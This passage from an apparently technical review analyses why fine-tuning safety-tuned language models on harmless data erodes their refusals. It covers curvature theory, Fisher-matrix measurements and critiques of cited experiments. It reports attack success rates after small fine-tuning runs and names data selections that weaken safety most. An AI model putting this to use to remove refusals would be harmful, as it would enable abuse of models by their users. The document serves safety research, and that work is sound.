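*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, tests whether each task has a fixed subspace of useful weight changes. They trained a small transformer on four digit-manipulation tasks, made it forget one by training it on another, and then retrained it on the mixture. Over 100 steps of retraining, the overlap between the task's current gradient subspace and the starting one fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. Unrestricted retraining restored accuracy on the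 forgotten task to 30%, but retraining confined to the starting subspace reached only 10%.

They found the same drift in LoRA updates to two small GPT-2 models. The starting task subspace contained about 15% of the total retraining displacement, by squared length, while the span of the first ten steps contained about 77%. Some of that 77% is guaranteed, because the total displacement includes those ten steps. If all 50 steps had been perpendicular and equally long, their span would have contained 20%.

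The evidence against fixed subspaces is less consistent than the paper's main conclusion suggests. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko confined the LoRA retraining to the starting task subspace, accuracy improved by 0.052, compared with 0.060 without the restriction. They set this result aside as artificial, yet the poor result of the same test in the small transformer is central to their argument.

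A moving subspace doesn't prove that the model responds nonlinearly, either. The gradient of the loss is a sum of terms χ∇f(x), one for each training example. Even if every ∇f(x) stays fixed, χ shrinks on the examples that the model has learned, so the examples it still gets wrong dominate the sum and the main gradient directions rotate. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the gradients of the outputs. For a projection method, however, how fast the subspace moves matters more than why it moves. In the later nine-model study, the subspace for yes-or-no questions had changed measurably within 16 to 80 training steps. OGPSA refreshes its subspace on a similar timescale, every 5 or 30 steps.

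*Recoverable but Not Stationary* also gives a linear range for random changes to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The linear part dominated the change in loss when the noise was about 0.0001 per weight, and curvature dominated at larger scales. If the noise covered all of the model's roughly 500 million weights, its Euclidean length was about 2.2. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, curvature dominated at every scale.

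This range is far shorter than the one in the GPT-2 noise experiment, where a parabola fitted the loss up to 0.01 per weight. Both results can be right because this range ends where the quadratic term overtakes the linear one, while the GPT-2 range ends where terms beyond the quadratic become important. The results come from different models, but they suggest that a second-order theory may work for weight changes about a hundred times larger than a first-order theory can handle.

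### Applying the tests to refusal

None of these four experimental studies measures refusal or any other safety behaviour. Their language tasks are mostly classification or multiple choice, in which the model only has to rank a few short answers. A refusal is the start of a longer reply, and safety tuning has to change how the model replies to harmful prompts without changing its replies to other prompts.

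The method that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used on CLIP could be adapted directly. For a finished safety update Δθ and a refusal logit z(x), the first-order prediction at position a on the line from the original model to the tuned one is

z(x; θ₀) + aΔθᵀ∇z(x; θ₀).

Comparing this linear prediction with the real logit at several values of a would show where the response stops being linear, without the thresholds that make attack success rates hard to interpret. The comparison would have to be made on individual prompts, since errors can cancel in an average, and would have to include prompts from outside the tuning data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that running a linearised model takes two to three times as long as running the original, so the test would be practical for most of the models in the safety experiments.

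## When ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety

A safety-tuned model can stop refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless data. This is the main evidence against a long safe range, because updates from unrelated tasks should miss the few directions that matter for safety. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning often weakens safety even with LoRA.

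### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. This reduced attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, to zero. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions from Alpaca. The table gives results, in percent, for the models trained on 10,000 refusal examples.

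| Model | Later fine-tuning | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| | LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| | LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Full fine-tuning damaged Llama's general abilities so much that few people would use the resulting model. Its knowledge score fell by 16 points after 100 examples and almost to chance after 5,000. Qwen is a clearer case of safety failing before general ability, since two thirds of attacks succeeded when its knowledge score had fallen by only five points.

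These updates were probably not very large. The 100-example runs took about 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. If Guo and colleagues used Adam, no weight moved by much more than 0.00125, which is 6% of a typical weight of 0.02. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B kept refusing under random noise of 0.001 per weight. Fine-tuning therefore broke refusals with a change at most slightly larger than harmless noise, so the direction of the change must have mattered.

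### Why random updates should be harmless

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues first work out what fine-tuning would do if its direction were random. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and assume that the starting model θ* matches the ideal probabilities exactly. The safety loss Δu then equals the KL divergence from the starting model on safety prompts. For a short move it is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those prompts. A random move of length η in a model with n weights has an expected loss of

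η²·trace(F)/(2n).

When the moves are random, the loss depends only on the average curvature, which is why they did so little harm in the invented billion-weight model. Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this baseline predicts.

The simplest explanation is that training updates are not random. If the fine-tuning gradient has a component of size c along safety directions with curvature λ, safety starts to fall immediately, and the loss of safety grows like ½λc²t², where t is training time. Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime. Their main theory covers the less obvious case where the gradient starts nearly perpendicular to these directions.

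### How curvature can bend the path

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, H its Hessian, and P the projection onto the d directions in which safety is most sensitive. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and all the others add up to at most ε.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the gradient almost misses the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
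- **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns towards them as training proceeds, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights after time t are

θ(t) = θ* − tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

The first-order term, −tg, avoids the sensitive directions, but the second-order term need not.

A model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, shows how fine-tuning can erode safety. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x + kxy and the safety loss is ½λy². At first, training only increases x, which doesn't affect the safety loss. But the slope of the fine-tuning loss in y is kx, so as x grows, training also pushes y down. After a short time t, x ≈ t and y ≈ −½kt², so the safety loss is about λk²t⁴/8.

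The general law comes from two theorems. One says that the safety loss is at least ½‖F^½P(θ − θ*)‖², apart from a third-order error. The other says that ‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ is at least ½γt², apart from an error of order t³ and a term for any initial overlap. Without these corrections, the result is

Δu ≥ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

The paper's corollary instead gives a loss of order λγ²t⁴, which counts the curvature twice because γ already includes F^½. In the two-weight example, γ = k√λ, so γ²t⁴/8 is the loss found above. Doubling λ doubles that loss but quadruples λγ²t⁴. The extra λ would be correct if γ measured the turning of the path without the Fisher weighting, as it does in the paper's informal summary. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴.

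If safety loss grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, a smooth decline in safety could look sudden. A loss of 0.01 after 25 steps would grow to 0.16 after 50 and 2.56 after 100.

The proof has a more serious gap, however. The distance moved grows in proportion to t, so the third-order error in the first theorem is of order t³. Early in training this error can be larger than the t⁴ term, and then the bound guarantees nothing.

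Safety does not have to fall at all, even when the condition holds. Changing the safety loss in the example to ½λ(y + ½kx²)² leaves γ and the Fisher matrix at the start unchanged, so the condition still holds. But the path y ≈ −½kx² now follows the bottom of a curved valley, and the fourth-power loss disappears. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety under their condition as inevitable, but the result in their appendix, which allows the sensitive directions to rotate, also requires γ to exceed a constant that depends on how fast the Fisher matrix changes.

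The law is also local, since it comes from expanding both the path and the safety loss around θ*. Any initial overlap makes the loss grow like t² at first, so the t⁴ term can dominate only later, and only if the expansions are still accurate by then. The theory describes a way safety can fail near θ*, but it doesn't give the radius within which the expansions are accurate.

### What the experiments tested

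Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the models' replies to 520 harmful AdvBench prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and LLaMA scored 1.11.

| Group | Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
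| | 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| | 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Seemingly benign | 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| | Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| | Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful | 100 harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper reports that all fine-tuning made models more harmful, but LLaMA's harmfulness score stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics. Two of the three "seemingly benign" datasets contain bad advice, and the third contains Alpaca examples selected for their tendency to weaken safety, so this group doesn't test harmless data. The strongest evidence of harm from ordinary data is Qwen's score of 3.42 to 3.63 after training on 100 mathematics problems.

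To test the geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score for each finished update,

vᵀFv,

where v is the weight change to one matrix, compressed to 4,096 numbers by a random projection. They estimated F from 100 safe replies. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the safety loss that local theory predicts for the update. Under full tuning, the scores for the two bad-advice datasets resembled those for harmful data, while the benign datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples did not stand out from the benign group, although they made both models much more harmful. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, which the paper tentatively attributes to intruder dimensions.

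The score does not show that curvature caused the damage. An update would also score highly if it overlapped with the sensitive directions from the first step, or if it were longer, since doubling the length quadruples the score. The mathematics data scored low on Qwen but caused almost as much harm as the selected Alpaca examples.

No experiment fitted the exponent. Springer and colleagues scored each model only at the end of training, and they did not measure γ because doing so required too much compute for models of this size. Tracking the KL divergence on safety prompts over many steps would show whether the divergence grows like t² or t⁴.

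Guo and colleagues came closer to separating direct overlap from curvature. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful data, and fine-tuned on the 100 that matched least (the low-conflict set). For the Llama model with 256 refusal examples, attack success was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. Curvature would explain why attacks still succeeded so often, but the low-conflict examples may also have overlapped directly with the safety directions to some extent. A second ranking method gave less consistent results, and for the model with 10,000 refusal examples, the low-conflict set did more damage than a random one (70.6% against 63.4%). *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, looks for the cause in the original safety data and their similarity to the fine-tuning data.

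### Whether safety has directions of its own

Initial orthogonality is plausible only if useful tasks and safety depend on different directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They took the leading singular directions of the weight change from a base model to its chat version, or to a version tuned only for safety. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful data or a mixture, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

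For Qwen2.5-3B, training on the mixture raised GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the leading half of the directions gave 65% accuracy and harmfulness of 1.69, while keeping a random half gave 64% and 1.57. The leading directions therefore raised both accuracy and harmfulness more than random ones did. Removing the leading directions from an update lowered both, although it should have lowered harmfulness selectively if those directions were specific to safety.

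Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main subspaces of different updates. The largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates in the chat models, and between the mathematics and safety updates in the safety-tuned models. The researchers conclude that safety has no linear subspace of its own and that filtering updates must reduce harm and usefulness together.

The separation is sometimes better. For Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the leading quarter of the directions raised harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.56, while keeping a random quarter raised it only to 1.40, and accuracy was 75% both times. The activation test is also weaker than it appears. Harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping subspaces, but two sets of vectors can share their main directions of variation and still lie on opposite sides of a plane.

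These results are consistent with low-rank sensitivity. A large weight change in some direction does not mean that the Fisher matrix is large there, and the condition does not require the sensitive directions to affect only safety. But the results do make initial orthogonality less likely. If mathematics and safety share directions, ordinary fine-tuning can damage safety from the first step, even without the effect of curvature.

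### Refusals that come back

Guo and colleagues also measured the Fisher matrix, and their results only partly fit the Alignment Instability Condition. Sensitivity was concentrated, as the condition states. On refusals, the largest eigenvalue in each matrix made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% on science questions. But refusal training had reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, which left the safety-tuned model in an unusually flat region, whereas the condition places it in a sharp one. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue rose 11-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the final matrix of its feed-forward block, but kept falling in the middle layers.

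Some of the flattening may occur because the gradient on a refusal shrinks as the model becomes more confident in refusing. Raising the probability of refusal from 90% to 99% reduces the Fisher matrix a hundredfold, even if the refusal logit remains just as sensitive to the weights. But this reduction is the same for every layer, so it can't explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle ones flattened.

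Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activation from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the change occurred, because the final activation almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would also undo the effect of a change in any earlier layer.

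The ease of recovery is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. For the Llama model with 10,000 refusal examples, starting each reply with an apology reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the weights. After full tuning on 5,000 examples, recovery lowered scores on the reading test BoolQ by 11 points (Llama) and 13 points (Qwen) for the models with 10,000 refusal examples. Guo and colleagues do not report testing whether the recovered models also refused harmless requests.

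*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes faster re-alignment in models that have had such training before. But *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning can destroy the internal boundary between harmful and harmless inputs in guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%. However, all of its outputs had become ambiguous, so it may no longer have been able to give any usable verdict.

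### How the result depends on settings

Harmless fine-tuning does not always reduce safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. They varied the rank and choice of layers, kept the learning rate fixed, and tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts after each of five passes through the data.

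Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B was less safe, and Qwen3-4B was safer. The fourth-power law describes only the start of training, so the later drop in harmfulness doesn't refute it, but the law can't be extended to a whole run.

Some apparent safety failures were scoring errors. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. But models trained on this task often answered harmful requests with a single letter, which the automated judge, Llama Guard 3, frequently marked as unsafe. Measured safety also depended on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of harmful requests from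 BeaverTails.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which projects parts of a finished LoRA update onto the weight difference between the chat model and its base model. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, this reduced harmfulness from 6.9% to 3.2% and accuracy only from 68.5% to 67.8%, a much better trade-off than Ponkshe and colleagues would predict. But for Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less safe and less accurate than plain LoRA. Each figure comes from the best of several training runs and stopping points, so small differences may be due to selection.

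### Adding safety and keeping it

Young's suggestion concerns how a safety update affects other abilities. The experiments on erosion instead measure how an update from another task affects the safety of a model that already refuses. A method can add safety without harming other abilities and still lose that safety after later fine-tuning, as happened with Guo and colleagues' models. Refusal training on 256 examples reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 7.3% to zero and lowered its knowledge score by only 0.3 points. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 72.4%.

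Later training may have lowered the refusal logit by more than safety tuning had raised it, so this failure does not imply a nonlinear response. If the two updates simply added up, though, the extra refusal training should have left the models safer than they would have been without it. Instead, after the same 100 examples, Qwen's attack success was lower without the extra training, at 63.6%, and so was Llama's (75.4% without it and 85.7% with it). However, later training started from different weights in each case, and so produced different updates, and the figures are averages of only two runs.

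The theory of curvature does apply to Young's question if safety tuning and the other task swap roles, so that safety tuning supplies the gradient g and a skill such as mathematics has a few sensitive directions. Curvature coupling is then one way a fixed projection can become outdated, although NSPO's short updates showed little sign of it.

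## Landscape structures proposed as explanations

Linear methods often preserve a model's abilities, yet training on a hundred harmless examples can undo its refusals. A good explanation of why linear methods often work must also allow for this failure. Of the five proposed structures, only additivity inside the network comes close to the linear response that Young suggests.

### Few sharp directions

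A loss may curve sharply in only a few directions of weight space, which ordinary updates mostly miss. In the invented billion-weight example, an update of length D, with a share q of its squared length in directions of curvature λ, raises the loss by

½λqD².

A long update can be harmless if q is small. But in any fixed direction that is not perfectly flat, doubling the length quadruples the damage, so the loss never stays constant and then suddenly rises. The relevant curvature is that of the loss on the ability at risk. A safety update must move in directions that affect refusal, but it may not move in those that affect mathematics.

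*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* compares the worst direction to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model. In a space with very many dimensions, a damaging direction almost certainly exists even if most directions are safe.

This explanation best fits the random scans, which show that models tolerate large random changes but only very small ones in the worst direction. It fits Guo and colleagues' results least well, because a short run of harmless training moved the model along the sharp directions for refusal.

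A direct test would take tiny steps forwards and backwards along a finished safety update, measure the slope and curvature of an ability's loss, and use them to predict the alignment tax of the full update. Shuffling the entries of each matrix in the update would give a second update of the same length in a different direction. If this explanation is right, the curvature should predict the damage from both updates.

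### One connected low-loss region

Linear mode connectivity means that the loss stays low along the straight line between two trained models. *BUMP* (2026) credits Frankle and colleagues (2020) with the usual measure, the loss barrier. For models A and B with about the same loss, it is

max L((1 − a)θ_A + aθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)), over a from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues found that two training runs with the same initial weights but different random data order end in connected models if they share a short first stretch of training (*Model Merging*, 2026). Without that shared stretch, the midpoint between the models often has a severe barrier unless researchers first realign the two networks, for example by reordering their neurons (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity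 and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies such realignment to independently trained language models. Safety tuning shouldn't need realignment, because the original and tuned models share all of pretraining.

The equal-loss condition is a problem for safety tuning, whose purpose is to make the two models differ on harmful requests. Even on an ability test, a loss of 2.0 before tuning and 2.2 after gives a barrier of at least 0.1 if the loss rises in a perfectly straight line. The height above that line is a better measure:

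L(θ(a)) − (1 − a)L(θ₀) − aL(θ₁).

Connectivity predicts that this height stays near or below zero, however far apart the two models are. It makes no prediction for points beyond either model. It also doesn't imply that averaging improves the trade-off, since results that change in a straight line from one model to the other also fit the prediction.

Connectivity therefore explains averaging best, although averaged models often perform better than connectivity requires. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) mixed models from before and after alignment and found mixtures that were more accurate than either. These mixtures also recovered much of the calibration lost in alignment, meaning the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Connectivity explains extrapolation worst, because extrapolation goes beyond the line segment between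 the two models.

Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses connectivity to justify mixing an instruction-following language model with a reasoning model, but does not test refusals. A connected path also need not be flat. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that curvature varied more than loss along low-loss lines between image classifiers. An averaged model could therefore match the loss of the two originals but react more strongly to later fine-tuning.

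Researchers could test connectivity for safety by tuning the same model twice on the same refusals in different orders. The two tuned models should have similar losses on both harmful and ordinary prompts. If those losses stayed low along the whole line between the two models, even where the curvature at one end predicted a large rise, connectivity would explain a result that a small number of sharp directions could not.

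### Updates that add up or stay apart

Under weight disentanglement, each update changes the model only on its own inputs, so a safety update would have no alignment tax at any length. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, report a weaker property. If two models start from the same pretrained weights and learn different tasks, averaging their weights approximately averages their activations:

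f⁽ˡ⁾(aθᵢ + (1 − a)θⱼ) ≈ a·f⁽ˡ⁾(θᵢ) + (1 − a)·f⁽ˡ⁾(θⱼ),

where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l. The relation should hold at every layer and for every a between 0 and 1.

Zhou and colleagues compared the direction and length of the two sides in several kinds of image classifier and in T5, a text model. The match was close even for models that did not satisfy linear mode connectivity. It improved with more pretraining and when the pretraining and fine-tuning data were more similar. Similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less. Zhou and colleagues left large language models to future work.

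They also prove that the error for a single output is at most

½a(1 − a)λmax‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²,

plus third-order terms, where λmax bounds the output's curvature at a reference point. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this limit, so the theorem gives no assurance for large updates. The actual error can be much smaller if the line between the models misses the sharp directions.

Cross-task linearity seems to contradict Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who found that a first-order expansion loses much of the gain from fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues answer that their relation is only approximate, and a small error at the midpoint can occur alongside a large error in the expansion. Suppose an output follows a parabola between the original and tuned models, and at the midpoint it differs from the straight-line value by 10% of the total change. Extrapolating from the slope at the original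 model then gives either 60% or 140% of the total change.

One of their checks is also easy to pass even when activations change nonlinearly. They made two models, one by adding a task vector to the pretrained model and one by subtracting it, and tested whether the average of the two models' activations matched the pretrained model's. A change proportional to the cube of the distance would pass, because the changes in the two directions cancel.

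If cross-task linearity also holds between a model and its safety-tuned version, it can explain why averaging improves the trade-off. The averaged model's logits are then the average of the two models' logits. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of any mixture lies on or below the straight line between the two models' losses. Zhou and colleagues use the same argument to prove that models with equal losses are linearly connected if cross-task linearity holds exactly.

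For example, suppose tuning raises the refusal logit on a harmful request from −2 to 2 and lowers the logit of the right answer to an ordinary question from 3 to 1. The table shows the safety gain and the alignment tax, both measured by cross-entropy loss, each as a share of its value in the tuned model.

| Position on the line | Refusal logit | Right-answer logit | Safety gain | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
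| a = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 72% | 30% |
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| a = 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 105% | 244% |

Averaging keeps most of the gain with less than a third of the tax, while extrapolation adds little gain and a lot of tax. The logits change linearly throughout, so all the curvature comes from the loss.

Zhou and colleagues derive from cross-task linearity that the output under several updates is roughly a sum of terms, one for each update, and present this as a link to weight disentanglement. However, the theorem doesn't ensure that each term affects only its own task, so a safety term may not vanish on mathematics questions. The theorem also requires cross-task linearity to hold well beyond the strength at which the updates are combined, up to nine times that strength for eight updates.

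Mou and colleagues' LoRA results fit this explanation best, because LoRA changed activations more selectively than full tuning did. Harmless fine-tuning fits worst, because training on general instructions can make a model answer harmful requests, which would not happen if the training changed the model only on those instructions. Additivity also has limits on general tasks, since Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that full-size updates interact nonlinearly in several language models.

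Applying a safety update and a mathematics update separately and then together could test both properties. If the updates are additive, the combined change in activations should equal the sum of the separate changes on every prompt. If each also affects only its own kind of prompt, the safety update should not change activations on mathematics prompts, nor should the mathematics update change them on harmful prompts.

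### Margins

A model's answer can stay the same while its logits change. The margin m is the gap between the logit of the chosen answer and that of its nearest competitor. If an update narrows this gap by s per unit of a, the answer changes at

a = m/s.

A large update is harmless as long as it does not use up the margin.

The margin explanation fits the random scans best, because similar values of m/s across prompts would produce their flat floors and sudden edges. It fits Guo and colleagues' extra refusal training worst. That training should have widened the margin for refusing, yet the models answered more attacks after later fine-tuning. The explanation is consistent with this result only if the extra training also increased s, making the margin easier to erode.

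Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, offer a mathematical version for linear classifiers. A matrix W_pre has already been trained on an old task, and LoRA adds BA to it to fit new examples, with a penalty on the size of B and A. In the simplest case, the new examples are perpendicular to each other and to the old ones. The best BA then outputs zero on every old example, and W_pre outputs zero on every new one.

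Xu and colleagues measure forgetting by the normalised margin, which is the smallest gap on the old examples divided by the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix. If W_pre has norm ρ and BA has norm Θ, adding BA multiplies the normalised margin on the old examples by

ρ/√(ρ² + Θ²).

When the two norms are equal, the normalised margin falls by 29%, but only because the denominator grows. BA has no effect on the old examples, so their logits and answers stay the same however large BA becomes. In this model, the separation of inputs protects the old ability, not a wide margin.

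The same separation makes merging possible. Xu and colleagues choose mixing weights that give every task the same smallest gap. If the original classifier and eight separately trained adapters (updates BA) all have the same normalised margin, the merged model has a third of that margin.

They acknowledge that near-perpendicular examples are a strong assumption. The more general version requires any two new examples to have a similarity below 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of new examples. For 1,000 examples this limit is about 0.001, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

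None of the paper's experiments involved safety tuning. On image and text classification, its merging method retained an average of 93.32% of the separate adapters' accuracy, compared with 92.87% to 93.15% for five other methods. This small difference is weak evidence that margins explain why merging works.

For safety tuning, researchers could measure m and s for each prompt at the starting model and use them to predict the order in which the answers change along an update. If the answers changed in a different order, that would mean either that the response is nonlinear or that something other than the initial margins determines the order.

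### A loss surface that survives fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues propose that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss surface for harmful content. Under this hypothesis, adding the same weight change to the original and tuned models would give the same loss, apart from a constant shift or change of scale. This predicts that a repair direction found at the original model still works after a large update. It does not predict how far a model's weights can move before its refusals fail, or how much safety tuning reduces its abilities.

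Bach and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning safety-trained chat models on Dolly, a set of general instructions with answers. They computed the loss on each test example before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of losses.

| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | Harmful content (HEx-PHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.995 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.994 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.994 |
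| Llama-2 7B | −0.055 | 0.056 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.199 | 0.291 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.771 |

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact in a separate region of the landscape. But the correlation offered as evidence ignores any shift that all examples share, so it stays at 1 even if the loss on every harmful example falls by the same amount. In Llama-2 7B, the correlation was a poor guide to both safety and ability. It was 0.992 on harmful content, yet LoRA training on Dolly raised the share of harmful replies from 0% to 21.4%. It was near zero on general data, but accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 20.1% to 19.6%.

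The comparison also lacks a suitable control. Alpaca and Dolly are both sets of general instructions, so training on Dolly could change the losses on both for reasons unrelated to safety. A fairer control would be harmless text that differs from Dolly as much as the harmful requests do.

In a second test, Bach and colleagues compared the curvature of LLaMA-3 8B's loss before and after fine-tuning. They computed the loss on a 20 × 20 grid along two directions derived from the model's gradients, then correlated the curvature at matching points. Their measure of structural difference, 100% × (1 − |r|), where r is the correlation, was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. After LoRA training, the figures were 12.79% and 71.98%. Because the measure uses the absolute value of r, it would count a surface with all its curvature reversed as unchanged. The grid also extended only 0.01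 times each direction vector either way, so it tested the shape close to each model, not over a large update.

They then used curvature to repair the tuned models. The update has the form

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm,

where ∇L_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful content and H is the curvature of the loss on data the model should continue to handle well. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where that data is sensitive. For Qwen2.5-7B, harmful replies fell from 24.7% to 1.5%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to the original 76.4%.

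This success is weaker evidence for a preserved surface than it seems, because each repair step also shrinks the LoRA weights, which moves the model back towards the original chat model, as averaging does. That could restore both refusals and mathematics even if the curvature had no effect. Qwen's correlation with the original model on Dolly also rose during the repair, from 0.014 to about 0.46. Shrinking the LoRA weights alone would be a useful comparison.

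Guo and colleagues' study contains both the result that fits this explanation best, the quick return of refusals, and the one that fits it worst, the curvature measurements. Fine-tuning sharpened the last layer while continuing to flatten the middle ones, so the sensitivity of refusals did not keep the same pattern. A better test than a correlation would be to compare the actual size of the curvature before and after tuning, in the same directions and on both harmful content and unrelated harmless text.

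### Which explanations fit together

In the table, "fits" means the explanation predicts the main result, "partly" means it predicts only some of it, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction. The last row gives the source of the most direct evidence.

| Case | Few sharp directions | Connected region | Additive or separate updates | Margins | Preserved harmful-loss surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
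| Averaging | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly | – |
| Extrapolation | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| LoRA safety tuning | Fits | – | Fits | – | – |
| Null-space projection | Fits | – | Partly | – | – |
| Random weight changes | Fits | – | – | Fits | – |
| Refusals lost after harmless tuning | Conflicts | – | Conflicts | Conflicts | Partly |
| Refusals quickly restored | – | – | – | Partly | Fits |
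| Most direct evidence | Language models, mostly general tasks | Image classifiers | Image models and T5 | Chat-model scans and linear classifiers | Chat models tested on harmful content |

Several of these structures can be present at once. If an update avoids the sharp directions, the changes it makes to activations stay closer to additive, and the straight line between the models' weights is less likely to cross a loss barrier. Margins can then keep any remaining change from altering the model's answers. But if updates act on completely separate inputs, neither curvature nor margins are needed to explain why old abilities survive.

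Other explanations conflict with each other. Under a margin account, the logits change across the floor of a basin, whereas in a truly flat basin they would stay constant. In the GPT-2 noise experiment, the loss rose even at the smallest step, which suggests that the logits change. Strict separation of inputs also conflicts with the finding that models can stop refusing after harmless tuning. A preserved loss surface is compatible with this finding, because the model can move to a less safe point on a surface of the same shape.

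The claim that safety occupies a region of its own is harder to defend. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of safety updates also matter for mathematics. They studied directions of weight change, while Bach and colleagues studied the shape of a loss, so both measurements can be correct. But Bach and colleagues' own models needed repair, which would have been unnecessary if ordinary fine-tuning left safety undisturbed, as they propose.
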